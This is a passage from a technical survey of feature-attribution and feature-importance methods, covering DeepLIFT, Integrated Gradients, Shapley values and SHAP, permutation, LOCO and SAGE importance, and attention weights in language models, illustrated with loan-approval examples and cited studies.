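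The Rescale rule can assign zero credit to a feature that the output requires. For example, when a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive changes before and after the negative ones, and does the same for the negative changes. In the same network, this rule gives each input half the credit.

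*Learning Important Features* tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both of two short patterns, which is a logical AND. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale each sometimes missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer fixed this. The result is persuasive because the experimenters had inserted the patterns themselves, so they knew where they were.

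The main objection to both propagation methods is that they break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3,1), with a reference of (0,0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. How much this difference matters depends on the question being asked. Training might produce either network by chance, and a loan applicant has no reason to care which one the bank got. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that without the axiom, scores may carry information about the architecture. An engineer studying the network's internal routes might want that information.

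### The Shapley value

We can also switch the features from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the output. Under AND, switching income first changes nothing, so the guarantor gets credit for the whole approval. Switching the guarantor first gives income the credit instead. Either order gives a complete set of scores, but there is no reason to prefer one.

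In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to a similar problem in game theory, where several players produce a joint gain and want to divide it. The Shapley value averages each player's contribution over every possible order of arrival. To apply it to a model, treat the features as players and choose a value function v(S), which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are present. With d features,

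φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the set S. The fraction is the share of all d! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, since the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

Suppose an absent feature takes its value from the fixed reference (0,0). Under OR, the feature added first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Under AND, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each feature is added first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 under both rules.

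The result changes when absent features take random values from a population instead of fixed reference values, and v is the average output. Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady income and half, independently, have a guarantor. Under OR, v is 3/4 when neither feature is known and 1 when at least one is. Income adds 1/4 if it becomes known first and 0 if second, for an average of 1/8. Under AND, v is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when one is and 1 when both are. Income adds 1/4 if it becomes known first and 1/2 if second, for an average of 3/8.

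| Reference | Income and guarantor under OR | Income and guarantor under AND |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| An applicant with only a guarantor | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Two independent fair coins | 1/8 and 1/8 | 3/8 and 3/8 |
| Half the population has both, half has neither | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The scores under AND are higher in the fair-coin population because approval is rarer there, so the output being explained is further from the average. In the last row, each rule approves half the population, and the scores no longer differ between the rules.

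Four axioms lead to the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total gain. For a model, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores.

The OR rule shows why the axioms allow only one division. With a reference of (0,0), OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. In the piece x₁, the guarantor adds nothing, so it gets 0 by the dummy axiom and income gets 1 by efficiency. In the piece x₂, income gets 0 and the guarantor gets 1 for the same reasons. In the piece x₁x₂, the features are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2. By additivity, income's score is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. Any value function can be split into pieces that each act like an AND of some group of features, so the axioms determine every score.

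### How SHAP estimates Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP, now one of the most widely used explanation tools. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. They also point out that LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation all explain an output as a constant plus one score for each feature present, and they prove that within this family only Shapley values have all three of the properties they call local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that absent features get no score. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

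The formula needs the model's average output for every set of features, which quickly becomes too expensive. KernelSHAP gets around this with a regression like LIME's, in which each set S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

With ten features, a set containing one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the input, but these weights are just as high for copies with almost every feature removed. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the output exactly for both.

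For the applicant under AND, with the reference (0,0), the constant must therefore be 0 and the two scores must sum to 1. The lender refuses people with only one of the features, so each score should be as close to 0 as this sum allows, and the best fit is 1/2 each. The linear model then outputs 1/2 for both kinds of applicant with only one feature, although the lender always refuses them. LIME with equal weights also had coefficients of 1/2, but it spread its error over all four applicants.

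When there are many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the possible feature sets. It also fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones (an interventional value function), although Lundberg and Lee's definition calls for values that fit the known ones (a conditional value function). The two methods give different scores when features are correlated.

Shapley values can be computed faster for models built from decision trees. A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. We can estimate v(S) by following the applicant's branch at each test of a feature in S. At any other test, we follow both branches and weight them by the number of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every set takes time that doubles with each added feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*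 (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, which sends all the sets down the tree together. It tracks what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, which is enough because the Shapley weights depend only on size. The running time then grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

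Lundberg and colleagues also give an example of a method that violates consistency. In a small disease model, patients with both a fever and a cough have a risk of 80 and everyone else has a risk of 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom 30. An older method for trees credits each symptom with the change in average risk when the tree splits on it. This tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. If 10 is added to the risk of everyone with a cough, the new tree splits on cough first, and the older method lowers cough's score from 40 to 25 even though the model relies on cough more. SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

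### Do the axioms leave only one answer?

Lundberg and Lee's theorem establishes SHAP as the only method with the right properties only after someone has fixed how to represent a missing feature. Defenders of SHAP often leave out this condition. The table for the loan rules shows how much the attributions depend on how missing features are represented. Every row contains Shapley values that satisfy the axioms for that row's value function.

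Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), is that the axioms constrain the scores in relation to v, while readers take them as guarantees about the model f. Suppose that each of an applicant's feature values is unique in the training data, and that v averages the output over the training cases that match the known features. Once any one feature is known, only the applicant matches. The first feature added is therefore credited with the whole difference in every order, so all the features get equal scores however the model uses them, even though the scores satisfy the axioms.

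Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's proof, which treats the symmetry axiom as redundant. A method that always adds income before the guarantor satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. But under AND, with a reference of (0,0), it assigns 0 to income and 1 to the guarantor, which violates symmetry. Restoring the symmetry axiom repairs the theorem, so this objection is less serious than the one about v.

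Fixing a single reference still doesn't end the dispute, because Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree about it. Suppose that a lender offers the smaller of two limits, min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ depends on income and x₂ on the guarantor. An applicant has limits of 1 and 3, and the reference is (0,0). Income is the smaller limit all the way along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it 1 and the guarantor 0. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because neither limit achieves anything until the other has arrived. Sundararajan and colleagues, who promote Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case, but their formula gives 1/2 each.)

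Each method has its own uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that both satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and a requirement that changing units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores alone. One further axiom decides between them:

- Demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value with a fixed reference. If the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated Gradients breaks this rule. If the applicant's income limit rises from 1 to 4, the guarantor's 3 becomes the smaller limit, and income's score falls from 1 to 0.
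- Proportionality singles out Integrated Gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. The Shapley value breaks this rule. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5,1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, which is exactly five to one, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

Both axioms sound reasonable, but no method can satisfy both along with the rest. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. That seems right, but the choice isn't arbitrary. For example, someone who expects a higher income to lead to a better score has a good reason to want demand monotonicity.

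Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the axioms too restrictive. They base this on a proof that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property (which they call sensitivity) must give scores equal to the gradient at some chosen point times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model can change the scores only a little, the size of the remainder depends on how curved the model is. All such methods therefore agree closely with gradient times input when the model is nearly linear, and they warn that these methods may share its faults, such as highlighting edges in images.

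The theorem matters less when a model is strongly curved. At the applicant's position, gradient times input gives each feature 0 under OR and 1 under AND, while Integrated Gradients gives each 1/2 in both cases. For a model that is close to linear, slope times distance is hard to improve on.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. It assigns scores to functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then builds other models from those functions. With two features and one natural choice of boxes, the score for income is the average output when income stays at the applicant's value and the guarantor varies evenly from 0 to 1. Each feature then scores 1 under OR and 1/2 under AND. These scores distinguish the two rules, but under OR they add up to 2, so they no longer divide the output between the features.

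### Is fair division the right model?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that an explanation should divide an output among features at all. Their mathematical objection is to the additivity axiom. Adding two games has little meaning in game theory, and they quote a textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". In machine learning, the axiom favours explanations suited to models that add their features. If a model instead multiplies its features, and these are independent with an average of zero, every feature gets the same share of the output whatever its value. For example, if the two features are 100 and 0.01, each gets half of their product, 1.

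Their other objections concern what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP compares the output with an average that nobody may ever have received. In the fair-coin population under OR, the average output is 3/4, but every applicant gets either 0 or 1. People also want to know what to do. Kumar and colleagues describe a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2 against an average of 0, so the feature's score is +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but the output is already at its maximum.

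In a related criticism based on logic, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that features irrelevant to a decision can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

Defenders can answer some of this criticism. Kumar and colleagues themselves discuss a proposal by Merrick and Taly to compare the applicant with actual members of a reference population. Each score then summarises a set of explanations of why the applicant's output differs from someone else's. The fair-coin scores work this way. Under AND, income's score is 1/2 against an applicant with neither feature, 1 against one with only a guarantor, 0 against one with only an income, and 0 against one with both, so its average score is 3/8.

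A well-chosen reference also makes the explanation more useful as advice. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused applicant with a reference applicant who matches them on everything they can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the whole difference in output is divided among features the applicant could change.

Kumar and colleagues concede that dropping the additivity axiom has a drawback. They describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms by giving dummy features nothing and dividing the output equally among the other features. Applied to a linear model, it would give every feature that matters the same score regardless of its coefficient.

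Defenders also have evidence that people find the division natural. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough, an equal split was the most popular answer. Lundberg and Lee told 52 others about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned $5 because their best score was 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers there, and in a similar test with 30 people, matched SHAP much better than they matched the other methods compared. Because these studies asked people to divide an amount, they show that Shapley values match many people's idea of a fair split, but not whether a patient or a loan applicant wanted to know how to split the output.

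*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an alternative it considers equally valid, the minimal sufficient subset, which is a smallest set of features that secures the prediction by itself. The applicant has two such subsets under OR, the income alone and the guarantor alone, and one under AND, containing both. For someone who wants to know what the approval depended on, this is more useful than Shapley values, which give each feature half in both cases. Shapley values make more sense when there is an amount to account for, such as a premium or a predicted sum of money, and the reader knows the reference.

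### Regrouping a feature

A division also depends on what counts as one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset that contains an exact copy of one of its columns. Under the AND rule with the fair-coin population, income and the guarantor each got 3/8. If the bank records the guarantor twice, and missing features take values that fit the known ones, the two guarantor columns get 1/6 each and income gets 5/12. Income now gets a larger share than the guarantor, although the bank makes the same decisions about the same people.

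Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that simply grouping a feature's values into bins can have a large effect on its SHAP importance. They trained a model on census data from Virginia to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. They then sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bin. Age fell from first place to fifth, even though the model was the same.

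A small example of theirs shows how this can happen. Four loan applicants are 30, 40, 50 and 40 years old, and SHAP is used to explain why the youngest, Ann, was refused. If the model is linear in age, her SHAP score for age is the coefficient times the difference between her age and the average of 40, or −10 times the coefficient. Suppose the ages are then grouped into "under 50" and "50 and over", and each is again replaced by its group's median. Ann's age becomes 40 and the average becomes 42.5, so her score is only −2.5 times the coefficient and her age no longer looks unusual.

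Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected feature from an auditor. They wrote a program that searches for bin boundaries that push age as far down the ranking as possible. The bins it found generally lowered age's rank more than ordinary bins did. They also merged racial categories. On a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

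Hwang and colleagues measured how often the new scores still added up to the model's original decision. On the income task, this held for about 89 per cent of people with two age bins and about 95 per cent with seven. The check is fairly lenient because it only tests which side of the threshold the total falls on. Even if the model is the same, it now receives Ann's age as 40, so part of the change in her score is a correct explanation of a slightly different input. An auditor who has only the prepared data can't see that difference, so they want audits to cover data preparation as well as the model.

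## Predictive importance: permuting, resampling and removing features

Predictive importance measures how much a model's error rises, on average over a dataset, when the model loses a feature. A bank auditing its loan model can use it to find which features make the predictions accurate. Dividing each output among the features doesn't show this. Calculating predictive importance requires the true outcomes, and because it is an average, it doesn't show which features mattered in a particular applicant's refusal.

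### Permutation importance

The best-known score of this kind comes from Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data that misses about a third of the cases, and Breiman used the missed cases as test data:

1. Run each tree on the cases it missed, and record the forest's error rate.
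2. Shuffle one feature's values among those cases, leaving everything else alone.
3. Run the trees again and record the new error rate.
4. Report the rise in error, then repeat the procedure for the next feature.

The same idea works for any model and any loss:

permutation importance of feature j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss on the original data

Shuffling keeps the same incomes in the dataset but assigns them to random applicants, so they no longer carry information about who repays. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't need retraining.

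In the fair-coin population for the loan rules, income and guarantor are independent. If the true outcomes follow the lender's rule, the model starts with no errors. Under OR, a new income value causes an error only if the applicant has no guarantor and the new value differs from the old one. Each condition holds half the time, so the error rises from 0 to 1/4. Under AND, income matters only for the half who have a guarantor, so the rise is again 1/4. The guarantor also scores 1/4 under both rules. Removing income under OR had no effect for the applicant with both features, but the global score also includes applicants without a guarantor, whose income determines the decision.

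One of Breiman's examples used the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue had an error of 4.3 per cent, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

In Breiman's diabetes data, feature 2 had the highest importance score, followed by features 8 and 6. With feature 2 alone, the error was 29.7 per cent. Adding feature 8 lowered it only to 29.4 per cent, while adding feature 6 lowered it to 26.4 per cent. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features are identical, a forest uses each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though a model that already has one gains nothing from adding the other.

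### Impurity scores in tree models

Tree models also have an importance score that requires no shuffling. The training algorithm chooses splits that make the resulting groups less mixed. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p) when a share p of the group gets approval. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of the reductions in impurity from all the splits on that feature.

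Under OR, with the independent applicants above, the impurity starts at 3/8. Splitting on income lowers the average to 1/4, and splitting the remaining mixed group on the guarantor lowers it to 0. Income therefore gets an importance of 1/8 and the guarantor 1/4, although they play the same role in the rule. A forest evens out this difference by averaging over trees that split in different orders.

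Impurity importance in random forests is biased towards features with many possible values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, generated 120 cases with a random binary outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Such features give a tree more places to split, and so more chances to fit noise.

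Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five features, as it should. But its values varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so a single run could still make that feature look important. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduced a correction that removes the bias from impurity importance and takes almost no extra time.

### Other ways to take a feature away

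Conditional permutation uses the same formula as before, but takes the new value of a feature, such as income, from people who resemble the applicant in other respects. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* because ordinary permutation favoured correlated features.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, trains a new model without the feature ("covariate" is another word for feature):

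LOCO importance of feature j = average loss of the model retrained without j − average loss of the full model

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. Its value function v(S) is the reduction in average loss when the model uses the features in S instead of giving everyone the same average prediction. The scores add up to the total reduction. SAGE can fill in the missing features conditionally or interventionally, and this discussion covers the conditional version.

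*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out which question about the data each method can be used to answer. The table applies their distinctions to the income feature, using squared error. The numbers are the same under OR and AND. In the last column, half the population has both features and half has neither.

| Method | Question | Independent features | Both or neither |
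|---|---|---|---|
| Use income alone | Does income help to predict the outcome by itself? | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Conditional permutation | Does income add anything once the guarantor is known? | 1/4 | 0 |
| LOCO | Does income add anything once the guarantor is known? | 1/8 | 0 |
| SAGE | Does income add anything to at least one set of other features, including the empty set? | 3/32 | 1/8 |
| Permutation | How much does this model's accuracy depend on income? | 1/4 | 1/4 |

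In the last column, the guarantor feature provides all the information that income does, so conditional permutation and LOCO give both features zero. The bank could stop recording either one, but the two zeros don't mean it could drop both. SAGE divides the shared accuracy equally between them.

In the column for independent features, LOCO is half of conditional permutation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves that this ratio always holds under squared error with ideal models. Apart from that factor of two, both scores also match the gain in SAGE's value function when the feature joins all the others. All three measure the average squared gap between the best predictions with and without the feature. Molnar's textbook warns against comparing LOCO directly with conditional permutation because only LOCO retrains the model, but the proof shows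 that they estimate the same quantity in different ways.

The same paper objects that SAGE can credit a feature that adds nothing to the others. Suppose an outcome is a multiple of one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. With ideal models, SAGE gives the second feature 18 per cent of the total credit. This would mislead someone choosing which features to collect. However, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, point out that people who interpret a model often want to know which measurements carry a signal, even if several carry the same one. For that purpose, giving every redundant feature a zero is unhelpful. Their own method converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and assigns the scores back to the original features. They say the results are unsuitable for choosing a minimal set of features.

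### What a score above zero implies

A permutation score above zero shows that the model's accuracy depends on the feature. It is tempting to conclude that the feature is related to the outcome, but Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample. The target y and the feature x₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model is

f = x₁ − x₂

The model always outputs 0, so its squared error is the average of y², which is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match with x₂. The error then becomes the variance of y − x₁ + x₂, whose three terms are now independent, so it rises to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The increase gives x₁ an importance score of 2, although neither feature is related to the target.

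The problem also arises when features are independent. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin by itself is useless for predicting the outcome, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way that coin lands. But a perfect model needs both coins, and shuffling either coin's values makes half its predictions wrong.

A feature can also score zero even though it affects the outcome. If it affects only how widely outcomes spread around their average, the best model under squared error doesn't use it, so both kinds of permutation give it a score of zero.

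Ewald and colleagues conclude that permutation importance shows whether a feature predicts the target by itself, and only if the feature is independent of the others given the target. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* disputes this. Under standard assumptions about noise, and if no feature is an exact function of the others, it proves that an ideal model's permutation score for a feature is zero exactly when the feature adds no predictive information to the others. The ideal model's predictions don't depend on a redundant feature, so shuffling it doesn't change them.

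The two coins support this reading, since each is indispensable once the other is known. The example with x₁ − x₂ falls outside the theorem because x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, but real models can behave much the same way without exact copies. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, x₂ was an almost perfect copy of x₁ and neither was related to the target. A linear model with interaction terms, trained on 7,000 cases, still learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts nearly cancel, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. The theorem is therefore a weak guarantee for a trained model whose features include near-copies.

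### Impossible combinations

In the population where everyone has both features or neither, the permutation score of 1/4 came entirely from combinations of features that no applicant has. Under OR, the model made its mistakes on the combination of an income and no guarantor.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) make this their main objection to the method. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

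They tested the effect on an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, so they should have ranked equally. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, those two ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates linearly and the true relationship was linear.

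A smaller simulation showed why shuffling features can give misleading scores for forests. The outcome depended only on x₁, while x₂ was useless but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shuffling x₂ creates cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, which are rare in the training data. To predict these cases, some trees average over training cases with high values of both features, and others over cases with low values of both. Changing x₂ therefore shifts the prediction, so the useless feature gets a positive score. Neural networks had a different problem, because their predictions for such rare cases varied widely between training runs.

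The errors can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house values. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values was only about 84, so predicting the average value for every house would have been far more accurate than using the model after the shuffle. When Borgonovo and colleagues kept the shuffled values realistic, the error rose by only 0.72, and the feature no longer ranked first. A random forest's scores changed much less, as one would expect, because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and, unlike a regression's, can't leave their range.

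### What the remedies cost

Conditional permutation needs a model of each feature given the others. A common method predicts the feature from the rest, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, and adds them back. This works if the errors are independent of the other features. It can still produce values outside the possible range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a scale on which its distribution is bell-shaped, then convert the results back. Their guarantee requires that the features jointly follow a normal distribution on that scale. The choice of method can matter a lot. When they generated the replacements with knockoffs instead, the score for zoned land fell only to 54.

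LOCO avoids modelling the features but has to train a new prediction model for each one. It also compares two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that conditional permutation correctly gives a useless feature a score near zero if either the prediction model or the model of the features is accurate, whereas LOCO needs the errors of its two models to cancel.

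Hooker and Mentch also consider shuffling the feature and then retraining the model. This takes as much computation as LOCO but keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

All these remedies change what the score means as well as how reliable it is. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct scores for the true function, the weighted sum of ten features. When the features are independent, a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores 0.167. When features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, their conditional scores fall to 0.033, below the 0.044 of a feature with a coefficient of only 0.5. These scores correctly measure what each feature adds to the others, but they don't show how much the pair contributes together. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing correlated features in pairs.

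The choice of importance measure can change how features rank, as in an analysis of bike rentals by Ewald and colleagues. They trained a random forest on 731 days of rentals with 12 features. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of 2011 in the top six, but in different orders. A high LOCO score suggests that a feature contains information about rentals that the other features lack. A high permutation score could instead reflect the feature's association with other features.

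In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Presumably the season and month already provide much of the same information. An analyst who trusted the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which was more useful alongside the other features.

### Confidence intervals and combined models

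All these scores are estimates, and they need to be computed on data the model hasn't seen. On training data, even features of pure noise can look important, because the model may have fitted the noise.

The right way to compute a confidence interval for an importance score depends on what the score describes. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in the R package *xplainfi*, distinguish three targets: one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relationship in the data. For one model, the analyst only needs to compare the losses of individual test cases with and without the feature. For the algorithm, the analyst must train it repeatedly on different samples of the data. Those samples overlap, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow, so the package includes a correction. Burk and colleagues cite one recommendation of 10 to 15 repetitions and another of 25.

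A standard t-test of whether a feature's importance score is zero relies on a normal approximation that can fail when the feature is useless. The test then labels too many useless features as important, especially when features are highly correlated. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports that no fully valid test exists for ordinary permutation importance. For conditional permutation, Reyero Lobo and colleagues offer a test that corrects the variance estimate and controls the false positive rate in large samples.

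Testing many features adds to the problem, because at the usual 5 per cent level about five of every 100 useless features would be expected to appear important. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the share of discoveries that are false. For confirming a specific finding, they recommend the stricter standard of limiting the chance of even one false discovery.

Retraining can also produce a different model that predicts equally well but relies on different features. One response is to score many such models and average the scores. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, find that for LOCO and SAGE it is better to average the models' predictions and score the combined model once. Averaging scores smooths out random variation but keeps the error that comes from each model's poor predictions. Averaging predictions reduces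 that error directly. For LOCO under squared error, and leaving aside noise from the finite sample, combining B models multiplies the error in the score by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55 per cent of its size. Conditional and ordinary permutation gain little, because they run the same model before and after the change, and most of its error cancels.

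Paillard and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by comparing the estimates with nearly exact scores from very large samples. They then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. A combination of ten models explained 62 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 54 per cent for single models. The combination's LOCO scores identified IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When they averaged the single models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

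A combined model suits a biologist who wants to learn about proteins, but an auditor should score the model that the bank uses to make decisions about applicants, even if a combined model would predict better.

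## Feature weights in language models: attention, tokens and internal features

Measuring predictive importance requires running or training a model again with altered data. A language model's features are tokens, and as it processes a text it computes an attention weight for each pair of tokens it connects. These weights seem to provide importance scores without this extra work, and many researchers have read them that way.

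### What an attention weight is

Take a network that rates the three-word review "truly dull film". It first turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It then gives each word a relevance value, raises e to the power of that value and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Values of 0.69, 1.95 and 0 become about 2, 7 and 1, which gives attention weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The network uses these weights to average the hidden states:

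output = 0.2 × h(truly) + 0.7 × h(dull) + 0.1 × h(film)

The weights are positive, sum to 1 and require no extra computation. Here the largest one falls on the word a person would pick. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found claims throughout the literature that attention makes models interpretable, but knew of no formal test of the idea.

One problem is that a word's hidden state can contain information about other words. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, 0 for "truly" and −3 for "dull", and the state for "film" is also −3 because "dull" has influenced it. With weights of 0.7 on "dull" and 0.1 on "film", the output is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−3) = −2.4. Swapping these two weights leaves the output at −2.4, but a picture of the weights would now highlight "film" instead of "dull".

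Attention weights are even harder to interpret in current language models, which compute attention separately in many "heads". Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 heads, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), so one token can have 512 different weights for another. Much of the attention also goes to the first token, whatever it is. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) measured its share at 52 per cent. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that this pattern keeps a model from mixing information from different tokens too much.

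*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token adds much smaller vectors to the average than other tokens do, so it may contribute little even when its weight is large. But a small vector can still matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) improved models' performance by turning the attention heads' outputs towards the direction of these vectors.

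### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other importance scores, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, networks that process a text in both directions, so each hidden state can depend on every word.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the hidden states mix information from different words.

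Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that a model had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few telltale words decide those cases.

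Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. The film reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings are bound to produce the same output. The new weights were also chosen separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so the search didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights.

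They first checked whether the models needed attention. When every word got the same weight, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) barely moved on a news dataset, from 0.964 to 0.960, so that kind of dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points, and for notes without diabetes the attention weights already varied a lot between runs.

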